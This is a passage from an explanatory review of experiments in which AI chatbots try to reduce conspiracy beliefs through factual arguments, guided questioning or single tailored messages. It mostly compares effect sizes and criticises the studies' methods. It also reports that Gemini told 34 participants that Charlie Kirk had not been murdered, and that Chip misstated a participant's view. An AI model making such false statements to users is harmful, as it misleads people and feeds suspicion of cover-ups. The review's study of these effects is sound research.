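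The researchers used a different version of Google's Gemini in each experiment. Because each version's training data ended before the event it had to discuss, they wrote a summary of the news into its instructions, separating confirmed facts from debunked rumours and from open questions such as the gunman's motive. In the Kirk experiment the model could also search the web. Half the participants had a debunking conversation of at least five rounds, a quarter argued with the model about cats and dogs, and a quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event with references to news organisations. The analysis covered the participants whose written views were conspiratorial, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment.

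Among participants who talked with the chatbot, belief in their own theory fell by 7.0 points more than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk killing. The fact list lowered belief by only about one point. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reported that the work had since appeared in *PNAS* and repeated Cornell University's claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the list. The arithmetic is right, but a ratio is unstable when the smaller number is so close to zero. It is safer to say that the conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in one experiment and by 6.5 points more in the other.

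Because little was known about Trump's attacker, Gemini used fewer facts than GPT-4 Turbo had against older theories. It spent more of its replies urging people to wait for evidence, pointing them to reliable sources and asking them questions. In the Kirk experiment, where more was known, it relied mainly on facts. The effects in the two experiments were about the same size, which might suggest that urging caution can substitute for facts when few are available. But the researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, and the events differed in many other ways.

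When discussing recent news, the model also made a kind of error that the fact-checker in 2024 had not found. In 34 cases in the Kirk experiment, it told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, even though its instructions described the killing. Only seven of these participants were among the conspiracy believers in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changed the immediate results. The error would still be serious for a company running a chatbot, because a person who already suspects a cover-up gains a new reason for suspicion when an AI says that a widely reported killing never happened.

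Evidence against an antisemitic conspiracy theory might have little effect on someone who believes it because it fits their dislike of Jews. In January 2025, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reduce such beliefs, with 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the report, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control conversation about working from home, which is within the range of the two experiments of 2024.

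A third group in this experiment read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, so they knew the researchers disapproved of it but saw no counterevidence. If participants in the debunking group had lowered their ratings only to please the researchers, this group should have lowered theirs by a similar amount. But the debunking conversation reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did. This is the best evidence so far that participants were not merely being agreeable, though a line of text puts less social pressure on a person than several minutes of courteous argument.

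The argument for personalised replies depends on people having different reasons for the same belief, and the participants' written reasons varied as much as that argument requires. Among the 112 people who discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that a hidden elite is deliberately replacing white populations, 60 per cent of the supporting claims were each made by only one person.

The effects were smallest for the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report two experiments run before the November 2024 election with right-leaning Americans, most of whom had voted for Trump in 2020. GPT-4 Turbo argued against the fraud claim using each person's own reasoning. In the second experiment, people's confidence in their own statement about the election fell by 3.1 points more than in a control group that had an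 unrelated conversation in the preregistered sample, and by 4.4 points more in the analysis the researchers labelled primary. The first experiment instead used a comparison group that talked to a model that told them they were wrong but was instructed not to reason with them. Confidence fell by 2.4 or 4.1 points more after the factual conversation, depending on the analysis.

The table compares the experiments. Each effect is the drop, in points, in belief in the participant's own statement. "Remaining" refers to the same belief.

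| Belief | Model | Comparison | Immediate effect | Last measurement | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any theory, first experiment of 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated conversation | 16.8 | 2 months | No significant loss |
| Any theory, second experiment of 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated conversation | 12.3 | Same day | Not measured |
| Attempt on Trump's life | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unrelated conversation | 7.0 | 2 months, other beliefs only | Not measured |
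| | | List of facts | 5.6 | | |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unrelated conversation | 7.5 | About 1 month, other beliefs only | Not measured |
| | | List of facts | 6.5 | | |
| Antisemitic theories | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Unrelated conversation | 13.1 | 35 to 44 days | 49% |
| | | Statement that the belief is a dangerous conspiracy theory | 9.3 | | |
| Fraud in the 2020 election, first experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | Contradiction without reasoning | 2.4 to 4.1 | Same day | Not measured |
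| Fraud in the 2020 election, second experiment | GPT-4 Turbo | Unrelated conversation | 3.1 to 4.4 | Same day | Not measured |

### Why some effects were smaller

The obvious explanation for the smaller effects after the two shootings is a shortage of facts, which is why Costello and colleagues had expected the method to work poorly there. They were more surprised that it worked at all. They suggested that urging patience may be enough to weaken new beliefs, because these are not yet firmly held and believers also have little evidence in the first days.

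The choice of participants probably matters as well, because undecided people have less belief to lose. In 2024 the researchers analysed only people who rated their theory at 50 or more. After the shootings they also included people whose written views GPT-4o had classed as "maybe" conspiratorial, and in the Trump experiment that group's average agreement that there had been a cover-up was 48.5. In the Kirk experiment, stronger initial beliefs fell further, as expected, but in the Trump experiment the strength of initial belief made no clear difference.

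Neither explanation works for election fraud. Officials, courts and journalists had been producing evidence about the 2020 election for almost four years, and the participants were firm believers. In the 2024 experiments, among people whose focal theory was fraud in the same election, belief fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group. Those people had chosen the subject themselves in a survey unrelated to elections. Hopkins and colleagues instead recruited Trump's side of the electorate with another election approaching, when conceding the point may have felt like helping the opponent. These participants still responded to evidence, but party loyalty may well have reduced the conversation's effect by more than half.

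In the second experiment's preregistered sample, a model that contradicted people without giving facts lowered their belief that fraud had changed the election result at least as much as the factual conversation did (3.3 points versus 2.8). However, only the factual conversation reduced confidence in the statements people had made in their own words. Perhaps plain disagreement is enough to shift an answer to a general question, while changing belief in a specific claim requires a reply that addresses it. The two estimates for the general question are too close and too imprecise to show whether this explanation is right.

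Giving people more information might have a larger effect. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a treatment that gave Republicans a large amount of accurate and balanced material about American elections. The treatment durably raised their general confidence in elections and their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud, which earlier fact-based treatments had failed to do. If the result holds up, the effects in *Dialogues on Democracy* may have been small because people can learn only so much in one short chat about a subject on which their side has heard the opposite for years.

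### What was left a month or two later

Apart from the first experiment of 2024, only the antisemitism study measured the focal belief again after a delay. Of its 1,224 participants, 896 returned after about five weeks. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49 per cent of the original change remained, which seems much worse than the 2024 result.

They used each person's immediate change in rating to predict that person's total change a month later, adjusting for the starting rating. An estimate of 1 would mean that the immediate changes lasted completely, and 0 that they vanished. The estimate was 0.49, so if one person's rating had initially fallen 20 points further than another's, that gap would have shrunk to about 10 points after a month.

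The debunking group's average rating fell from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and was 70.3 a month later, so four fifths of the drop remained. The gap between the groups still narrowed over the month, which Rabb and colleagues attribute mainly to the control group, whose ratings drifted down through regression to the mean.

The reassurance they offer is only partial, because people in the debunking group were also selected for high first ratings, which would probably have drifted down even if they had never argued with Claude. The debunking group ended the month 12 points below its start, so if the drift was 6 points, the conversation would account for only the other 6. By that reasoning, "about half" describes what remained of the conversation's effect better than "four fifths" does. The 49 per cent may be somewhat too low, though, because part of any immediate change comes from careless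 use of the slider and disappears by the next survey whatever the person believes. The result is also closer to the 2024 one than it seems, since Costello and colleagues tested whether ratings had moved since the conversation, and by that standard most of the fall in this experiment lasted too.

The conversation in the antisemitism study changed prejudice less than belief. It did not significantly change how favourably participants as a whole viewed Jews, but among the 266 who began with an unfavourable view, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. By the same method, an estimated 53 per cent of this increase remained after a month, but a simple comparison of the groups at that point no longer showed a significant difference. The conversation also lowered belief less among the participants who were most conspiratorial and most hostile at the start.

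After the two shootings, the researchers asked whether a debunking conversation about one event makes people less suspicious of the next. They did not have participants rate their original theory again, so they could not measure how much of that change lasted.

The Trump experiment found encouraging signs that the effect lasted and extended to a new event. Two months after the first shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. In a new survey about that event, 270 of the original believers took part. Those who had talked to the debunking model had about half the comparison group's odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth (odds ratio 0.48, interval 0.29 to 0.78). If half of the comparison group thought so, about a third of the debunking group would. But the researchers had not preregistered this study,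 and more than 40 per cent of the believers did not return.

The researchers preregistered the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, and its results were weaker. A few weeks after the killing, a man attacked a Mormon church in Michigan, and 872 of the believers from the Kirk experiment took a survey about it. The debunking conversation had made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs about the attack (a 0.5-point fall, with an interval from a 3.3-point fall to a 2.4-point rise). The researchers suggest that too few people held such beliefs for them to fall much. Belief in general conspiracy claims, such as that small secret groups control world politics, was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, which was barely statistically significant. When the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

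The researchers note that 3.3 is close to the 2.5-point fall in other conspiracy beliefs found at two months in 2024, but the earlier figure compares the debunking group with its own starting point, while the later one compares it with other groups. They also estimate that 12 per cent of each person's immediate change of mind about the Kirk killing carried over to beliefs about the church attack, and 19 per cent to the general claims. These percentages measure spillover to other beliefs, so they are not comparable with the 49 per cent in the antisemitism study. They also include changes from any cause, and the researchers call them only suggestive.

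*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), a study by other researchers, bears on whether people learn something general from these conversations. For a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake and discussed their judgements with an AI system. The discussions reduced belief in false items, but participants did not become lastingly better at spotting them on their own. A study this small could easily have missed a modest improvement, and judging a headline takes different skills from doubting a conspiracy theory. Still, the result fits the Kirk follow-up better than the Trump one.

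## A chatbot that asks questions and gives no facts, 2024

The experiments described so far tested whether a model can change minds with factual arguments. A gentler approach is guided questioning, in which the model asks people to examine their own reasons and doubts and supplies no new facts. Because guided questioning still addresses the belief, experiments on it are only indirect evidence about gentle non-engagement, in which a reply acknowledges the person or their feelings but does not discuss the belief.

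### Street epistemology

The best-known form of guided questioning outside the classroom is street epistemology, named after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Street Epistemology (2025), the blog of an organisation that promotes the method, describes it as a way to help people reflect on the foundations of their beliefs through respectful questions. The questioner asks how someone came to a belief and how reliable that way of forming beliefs is. Someone who learned from a documentary that NASA faked the moon landing might be asked whether documentaries have ever misled them, and what they would expect to see if the landing had been real. The questioner does not bring up evidence about the landing, such as facts about the radiation belts. Teachers use a similar technique called Socratic questioning, which *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical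 Fallacies* (2026) describes as a way to challenge students' assumptions and find errors in their reasoning.

Questions alone might weaken a belief because people tend to overestimate how well they can explain the way things work, a bias called the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people think they understand a zip until they have to describe, step by step, how it closes. Once they notice the gap in their understanding, they become less confident. A conspiracy theory looks like a good target, since anyone who tries to explain how NASA kept thousands of employees quiet for decades may realise they can't.

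It is less clear that the illusion extends to political beliefs. In a 2013 experiment, people became less supportive of a policy after they had to explain how it would achieve its goal. But in 2021 Crawford and Ruscio reported that three preregistered attempts to repeat that experiment closely had all failed.

### The experiment

Until 2024 only anecdotes supported street epistemology, because long one-to-one conversations are expensive to test on large samples. A chatbot can hold these conversations cheaply. In April 2024, Marco Meyer, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, and four American co-authors ran the experiment reported in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. They recruited 2,036 American adults, using quotas to match the census.

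Participants in the conspiracy arms rated their agreement with seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10. The theories included the popular suspicion that someone murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to cover up his crimes, and the claim that Taylor Swift's appearances with a football player were part of a plot to re-elect Joe Biden. From the theories each participant rated 6 or higher, the researchers chose the one rated closest to 8. They wanted believers who still had some doubts. They describe the eligible range as 6 to 9, but their methods section gives it as 6 to 10. They excluded people who rated no theory 6 or higher, and the main regression covers 1,236 people, roughly 300 in each of four arms.

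Participants in one arm talked for about five minutes with Chip, a chatbot running on GPT-4. The researchers instructed Chip to be friendly, curious and humble, to ask one question at a time, and never to evaluate or praise an answer. Chip asked participants whether their belief mattered to them, how they had come to hold it, what reservations they had, and how they would view evidence against it. It then gently challenged their assumptions and summarised the conversation.

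Two other arms had no chatbot. People in one listed their reasons for believing the theory in a text box, and people in the other listed the reservations that kept them from endorsing it fully. People in the fourth arm also listed reservations, but about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated their statement again.

The table converts the results to the 0 to 100 scale, where one step on the researchers' scale equals 10 points. The falls are rough estimates for a participant of average age, sex, education and ethnicity, based on the regression published with the article. The values of *d* are even rougher. Each is the fall divided by the spread of the changes in rating, about 20 points, so they cannot be compared with those from the GPT-4 Turbo experiments.

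| Task | Approximate fall | Approximate *d* | Fall beyond that for the ordinary belief (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with Chip | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 (−2.6 to 3.7) |
| Writing down reasons for the theory | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 (−2.8 to 3.4) |
| Writing down reservations about the theory | 6.5 | 0.3 | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.1) |
| Writing down reservations about an ordinary belief | 3.5 | 0.2 | – |

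The fall in each arm was statistically significant and no two arms differed significantly, but the four tasks may not have worked equally well. With about 300 people per arm, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 4 or 5 points, which is more than most of the falls. The researchers might have missed a difference even if one task was nearly twice as effective as another.

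### No untreated group

Meyer and colleagues concluded that reflection can weaken conspiracy beliefs, but their experiment can't separate the effect of reflection from regression to the mean. Street Epistemology calls the people who thought about food a control group, but they did the same task on a different subject and never rated a conspiracy theory a second time. No group rated a conspiracy theory, waited five minutes without the reflection task, and rated it again.

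Other experiments give some idea of how much ratings fall by themselves. In a later experiment by Costello and colleagues, published in 2026, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had an unrelated conversation. But those people had named a theory of their own, and probably held it more firmly than they would have held a statement supplied by a survey. The control group of the first GPT-4 Turbo experiment is a closer match. Its ratings fell by 3.3 points for listed theories that its members had first rated above 50.

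If ratings in the questioning experiment drifted down by a similar amount, Chip's questions lowered belief by perhaps one point. If the drift was the smaller figure of 1.4 points, the questions lowered belief by two or three. Both estimates are far below the effect of GPT-4 Turbo's factual arguments, which reduced belief by 12 to 17 points more than a control conversation did. However, the two projects recruited different people and chose their theories differently.

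The 2026 experiments of Costello and colleagues provide a partial test of whether writing down one's reasons weakens a belief. Most participants wrote out their evidence and then rated their belief, but 137 gave the rating first. If writing exposes gaps in people's understanding, those who wrote first should have been less confident. Their average rating was 2 points lower (80.5 against 82.5), but the interval for the difference runs from 5 points lower to 1 point higher. The illusion of explanatory depth may have a small effect here, or none. Everyone had briefly described their theory before either task, so some of the effect could have happened before either rating.

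The reasons task in the questioning experiment was also a weak test of the illusion, because people can list reasons for a belief without explaining a mechanism. For example, someone can give five reasons to suspect that Epstein was murdered without working out how the killer got into his cell.

The researchers took the second rating immediately after the task and did not follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the small drops in belief lasted.

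### What the chatbot added

Conspiracy belief fell about as much among people who wrote down their reservations in a text box as among those who talked to the chatbot. The estimated fall was largest in the text box group, though the difference could easily be chance. Developers therefore have reason to doubt that a friendly chatbot's questions add much beyond prompting people to think.

The published conversations suggest why. Questions can bring out doubts that a person already has, but they are of little use to someone who has never seen the evidence. One participant believed that the US Food and Drug Administration was suppressing natural cures. When Chip asked how they would view documents that contradicted this, they said they would look into it more. When it asked what evidence might challenge the belief, they could think of none. A model that was free to use facts could have offered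 some at this point, but Chip asked whether the belief had affected any important decisions.

### Ordinary beliefs weakened too

Belief in the statements about food fell about as much as belief in the conspiracy theories. Meyer and colleagues took this as a sign that conspiracy beliefs are not unusually resistant to reflection. They also recognised that the same questions could weaken true beliefs.

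Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, whatever the statement is about. If reflection caused both falls, guided questioning would make people less sure of things in general, and whether that helped them would depend on whether they had been wrong to begin with. The factual conversations of 2024 lowered belief in implausible theories much more than in plausible ones. A model that questions everyone in the same way can do this only if the person already knows which of their reasons are good.

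### The most conspiracy-minded participants

Before the experiment, participants answered four questions about their general tendency to see plots behind events, such as whether secret groups control wars and elections. Among the highest-scoring third, none of the four tasks significantly reduced belief. Some of the estimates pointed towards stronger belief, and Meyer and colleagues warned that reflection might backfire with the people policymakers most want to reach.

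That warning is reasonable but is based on weak evidence. A third of one arm is about 100 people, and a test on that many people would fail to detect a real fall of 4 points about half the time. A better check is whether the fall shrank steadily as conspiracy thinking rose. Among people who wrote down their reservations, the fall was about 5 points smaller for each step up the five-step scale of conspiracy thinking. Among people who talked to Chip, it was only about 2 points smaller per step, which could well be chance. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that asking strong conspiracy thinkers to list their doubts is unproductive, perhaps because they have few to list. It gives much weaker evidence that a conversation fails with them, and GPT-4 Turbo's factual arguments did lower belief in a similar group.

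The questioning experiment also found no significant change among people who called it extremely important that their view of the statement was accurate. This seems surprising, because people who care about accuracy should be the most willing to check. The researchers suspect that participants thought the question was about how confident they were that they were right. Regression to the mean could also contribute, since people who care little about a subject probably answer less consistently, and inconsistent ratings fall further when people answer again.

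### The case for asking questions

Meyer and colleagues also value the method for reasons other than the size of its effect. They argue that it respects people's autonomy and avoids manipulation because it encourages them to think for themselves rather than telling them what to conclude. This argument has some merit, since a person who gives up a theory after finding a flaw in it has not simply deferred to a machine.

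The method is less neutral than it sounds. The philosopher Peter Boghossian set it out in a 2014 book, *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, whose title shows where he hoped the questions would lead. Chip was likewise instructed to guide people towards contradictions in their beliefs, but participants read in the survey's introduction only that it would ask questions and would not state facts or opinions. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions in the earlier experiments were more openly persuasive, but so were its replies, and anyone who doubted its claims about radiation could look them up, whereas a question is harder to check. I would not call either approach manipulative on this evidence, but asking questions doesn't by itself make persuasion respectful.

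The researchers also argue that a chatbot which states no facts can't invent any. This is an advantage, especially after breaking news, when models are most likely to be wrong. Gemini, for example, sometimes denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered, and a chatbot that only asked questions would have had less opportunity to do so. Such a chatbot can still misstate what a person believes. In the published conversation about Epstein, Chip told the participant that they had agreed Epstein was "possibly murdered", but the survey statement didn't include the word "possibly".

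### Comparisons with factual correction

The obvious next experiment would randomly assign conspiracy believers to a questioning chatbot, a factual one or an unrelated conversation. Nobody appears to have published it. (A 2026 experiment included a model that tried to persuade without facts, but that model still told people they were wrong.)

The questioning experiment had no comparison group that did an unrelated task. The closest substitute is a study that had one but dealt with financial misconceptions. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) asked people about common misconceptions, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts markets, and analysed data from 721 of them. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to correct their misconception. Others talked to a version that discussed it without trying to correct it, wrote down their own reasons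 for believing it, or did an unrelated task.

Belief fell by 49 points more with the correcting model than with the unrelated task on a scale from −100 to 100, or about 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Neither discussion nor writing down reasons lowered belief on average, but both made people more likely to become noticeably surer of the misconception. This happened to 11 per cent of people after the unrelated task, about 20 per cent after writing down their reasons and 28 per cent after the discussion.

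The discussing model did not practise street epistemology, though. When Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the misconceptions directly, its answers on average agreed with several of them, so its replies may have endorsed some participants' misconceptions. It also seems to have had less chance to change minds, because only the correcting model's conversations had several turns. The researchers excluded 24 per cent of the people assigned to the correcting model, many more than in the other groups, partly because they wrote too few relevant messages. If those people had changed no more than the group with the unrelated task, the effect would be about 37 points instead of 49, which is still large.

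The result for writing down reasons is more useful here because the task closely resembles one in the questioning experiment. Its average effect was close to zero when measured against a proper comparison group. The beliefs were financial misconceptions rather than conspiracy beliefs, but people have less of their identity invested in such misconceptions, which should have made them easier to weaken.

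A trial on vaccination found no sign that a gentler style makes a chatbot more persuasive when it already provides facts. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) tested whether chatbots and government health materials would make parents more willing to vaccinate a child against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The trial included 1,297 parents. Compared with no intervention, the government materials raised parents' intentions by *d* = 0.53, a chatbot in its default style by 0.48, and a more conversational chatbot by 0.33. None of the three increased the number of parents who later reported having had their child vaccinated.

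Therapists also use careful questioning with patients who have delusions, but Chip's five-minute conversations with survey participants provide no evidence about how well it works in therapy.

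## Which part of the conversation does the work: the experiments of 2025 and 2026

A conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowered conspiracy belief far more than Chip's questions did, but the two chatbots differed in many ways. GPT-4 Turbo supplied facts, wrote hundreds of words at a time and argued against what people believed. The researchers had also told participants that it was neutral. Any of these differences might explain the larger effect.

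In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes. The numbers below come from the 2026 revision of the paper, which first circulated in 2025.

Researchers considered four explanations for the effect. The content of the arguments may change people's minds, because the model knows enough to answer almost any reason a believer gives. People may defer to a machine they think is impartial or well informed, whatever it writes. They may give in after several rounds of fluent replies. Or they may lower their guard with a patient partner that doesn't judge them. Canvassers who hold long, respectful conversations with voters have produced unusually lasting changes in attitude, and some researchers attribute those changes to the respect.

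Finally, the way the researchers measured belief might have produced part of the fall in ratings. Writing out their evidence may have affected how participants in 2024 first rated their belief, and the sentence they rated often contained some of that evidence. If the sentence was "NASA faked the moon landing, as the moving flag shows", someone who learned why the flag moved might give the whole sentence a lower rating but still think that NASA faked the landing.

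### Removing one ingredient at a time

An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient from a treatment that works and measure the effect again. If the effect shrinks, the ingredient was contributing to it. If the effect stays the same, the treatment works as well without the ingredient, but the ingredient might still work on its own, because the others may be making up for its absence.

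The first of the two experiments in *Just the Facts* followed the 2024 procedure closely, again with a version of GPT-4. The analysis covered 1,290 American adults in eight groups. One group had the standard conversation, in which the model argued against the belief with evidence, and the other seven each had a version with one change.

| Group | What the researchers changed | People | Fall in points (95% interval) |
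|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Information only | They told the model to inform people about the evidence, not to persuade them | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Short replies | They told the model to be as brief as it could, which halved its word count | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Declared aim | They told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
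| Debate | They told participants that they and the AI would debate the theory | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Statement without evidence | They kept participants' evidence out of the sentence to be rated | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Rating first | They took the first rating before participants wrote out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| No facts | They told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

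Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. Belief fell by about 7.2 points less in the group without facts than in the standard group (interval 2.8 to 11.4). Among people who started above 50, 16.5 per cent of the standard group ended below 50, compared with 5.7 per cent of the group without facts.

Compared with the standard conversation, the conversation without facts probably did a little less than the table suggests. This experiment had no group with an unrelated conversation, so every fall in the table includes whatever drop would have happened anyway. In the researchers' next experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in such a group. If the same happened here, the standard conversation lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the conversation without facts by about 2.4, or a quarter as much.

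The other results count against the rival explanations. Participants who knew that the model was meant to change their minds, or who expected a debate, had little reason to think it was neutral, yet their belief fell about as much. The two changes to the measurement made no clear difference either. When the rated sentence left out people's evidence, belief fell slightly more. If people were only conceding a point about the flag, it should have fallen less.

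These findings are weaker than the one about facts because the groups were small. Each comparison with the standard conversation could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect. A change that reduced the effect by 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed. The data also don't rule out that declaring the aim reduced the effect by slightly more than half.

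Costello and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For each of the six changes other than the ban on facts, the data were four to nine times as likely if the change made no difference as if it made one. For the ban on facts, the data were 11 times as likely if it made a difference. These ratios are a rough guide because they depend on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible beforehand. A simpler check is the average across the six groups, where belief fell by 0.6 points more than in the standard group, with an interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. On average, then, the six changes can't have weakened the effect much, though one may have helped a little while another hurt.

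The standard conversation had a smaller effect than in 2024, when belief fell by about 18 points in the first experiment and 16 in the second. It isn't clear why, since the procedure was nearly the same.

### What the model said without evidence

In the group without facts, the researchers told the model that it "MUST NOT" use counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It still had to clearly express disbelief in the theory. GPT-4 mostly followed these instructions. The conversations in this group contained fewer than one specific factual claim on average, compared with about 13 in the other groups. Only 2 per cent of the model's first messages cited a credible source, while 80 per cent did in the standard conversation.

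After stating its disagreement, the model instead used anecdotes or analogies about other false beliefs and acknowledged the emotions behind the participant's belief. 91 per cent of first messages contained a request to think about people affected by the events, such as victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks and first responders. Less often, the model raised the possibility that the theory was an emotional burden for the participant.

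By the researchers' measure, this model was as friendly as the standard one. It disagreed with participants and made more appeals to their feelings than the standard model did, but their belief barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary warmth combined with disagreement is not enough to change belief much.

The result is weaker evidence about gentler replies. The experiment did not test guided questioning, because the model could not ask people to examine their reasoning. It also did not test gentle non-engagement, because the model told every participant that they were wrong.

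### One message instead of a conversation

The model in the short-reply group wrote half as much but still answered people three times. To test whether the exchange itself mattered, Costello and colleagues ran a second experiment with OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans. One group had the full three-round conversation. Another read a single message from the model answering the reasons they had given, and could not reply. The rest had a control conversation.

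| Group | People | Fall in points | Ended below 50, among those who started above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 336 | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Control conversation | 203 | 1.4 | 1.5% |

The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 per cent), so most of the effect doesn't require give-and-take. The conversation probably adds something, however. The researchers estimated a 97 per cent probability that it worked better than the message, although the ordinary significance test fell short of the usual threshold (*p* = 0.08).

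More people abandoned the full conversation (5.1 per cent) than the single message (0.8 per cent), which could exaggerate the conversation's measured effect if those who left were the ones it had annoyed. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief, the conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control did, and the message by 10.3 points more.

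This is encouraging for developers, because many users who mention a conspiracy theory will read only one reply. But the participants had already answered two questions about what they believed and why. A user who writes only "we never went to the moon" hasn't said whether their doubts are about the flag or the radiation belts, so a chatbot might have to ask before it could do as well.

In both experiments, the researchers took the final rating immediately after the exchange. The effect of the 2024 conversation lasted for two months, but nobody has shown that the effect of a single message lasts that long.

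### Evidence, sources and rapport

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the model's first message in the earlier of these two experiments on 16 persuasion strategies, such as giving conflicting evidence, finding common ground or telling stories. Since many overlap, the researchers combined them statistically into five broader ones: facts and evidence, sources and experts, rapport, stories, and appeals to harm and empathy.

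They then examined which strategies were associated with larger falls in belief among people in the same group. A message that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence was associated with an extra fall of 4.9 points, and one that scored the same amount higher on sources and experts was associated with an extra fall of 3.2 points. Rapport had essentially no association with the change in belief (0.1 points, with an interval of about 2 points either way). The estimates for stories and for harm and empathy were slightly negative and not statistically significant, although a more flexible analysis found a small negative association for harm and empathy.

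These results are weaker evidence than the comparisons between groups, because the model chose its strategies in response to what each person had written, rather than having them assigned at random. If someone thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag moved, the model can explain that a rod held up the flag's top edge, and the belief may be easy to weaken because so much of it rested on that mistake. Someone who thinks that unnamed elites control everything has made a vaguer claim, which offers fewer facts to correct and may also be harder to give up. The use of evidence would then correlate with belief change even if the evidence had no effect.

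The associations shouldn't be taken literally. Added together, they imply that the change in strategies should have made the conversation without facts about 16 points less effective than the standard one, but in the study it was about 7 points less effective.

In a second analysis, GPT-4.1 extracted more than 30,000 claims from the first experiment, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted them into types. Nearly half were specific statements about the world, such as the temperature burning steel had reached. The standard conversation contained 26 claims on average and the short version 18, but the short version was at least as effective. The number of claims therefore doesn't seem to matter much once the model has made its main points.

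Participants also credited the facts. When asked after the conversation what was persuasive about "the AI's comments", most people whose ratings had fallen mentioned facts, evidence or logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. But the question's wording encourages answers about content, and people often don't know why they changed their minds. Those the model had failed to persuade complained of shallow answers and thin evidence, and also of bias.

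The best evidence about rapport comes from the randomized groups. When the researchers told the model only to inform people, or to keep its replies short, it dropped most of its courtesies. Its rapport score fell by more than a standard deviation in both groups, while its use of evidence changed little. Belief still fell as much as it did without these instructions. So a fairly businesslike reply can work about as well as a friendly one, though the experiment's margins of error are wide.

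Tone could still matter. No group talked to a rude model or to one warmer than the standard model. Participants were also paid to stay to the end, so a curt correction that does no harm in a survey may still drive away users who are free to leave. The participants came from the general public, so the result doesn't show how a model should speak to a person with a delusion, for whom the effect on distress and trust may matter more than a belief rating.

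### What counts as a fact

*Just the Facts* did not isolate the effect of facts as cleanly as its title suggests. The instructions for the group without facts banned reasoning as well as evidence, and the model also stopped citing sources and told many more stories. The researchers acknowledge that "facts" here means several things that usually occur together. Their experiment can't show whether people needed the information about the flag, the name of an authority behind it or an argument that linked it to their theory.

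Costello and colleagues' work on the two shootings suggests that argument matters. Gemini relied less on facts after the attempt on Trump's life, but the share of its sentences devoted to rational persuasion was only 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories. That category included pointing out that a claim had no evidence behind it, so the model could still argue even though it had few new facts.

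In the same work, lists of facts without an argument had far less effect than the conversations. The lack of dialogue can't be the whole reason, since a single tailored message did nearly as well as a conversation in the GPT-5.2 experiment. The most likely reason is that the lists, like the generic corrections in earlier research, weren't tailored to individual people.

This comparison is suggestive at best because the experiments used different models and conspiracy theories. Every version of the model in *Just the Facts* had the participant's reasons, so the researchers never removed tailoring. A direct test would give some participants a message written for another believer in the same theory. If those messages worked as well as tailored ones, tailoring would matter less than most researchers in this area assume.

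### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Researchers can also test deference to machines by keeping the messages the same and changing what people think is writing them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people talk with GPT-4o for two rounds about a belief it was instructed to weaken. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also had the model write in a more human style for half the participants.

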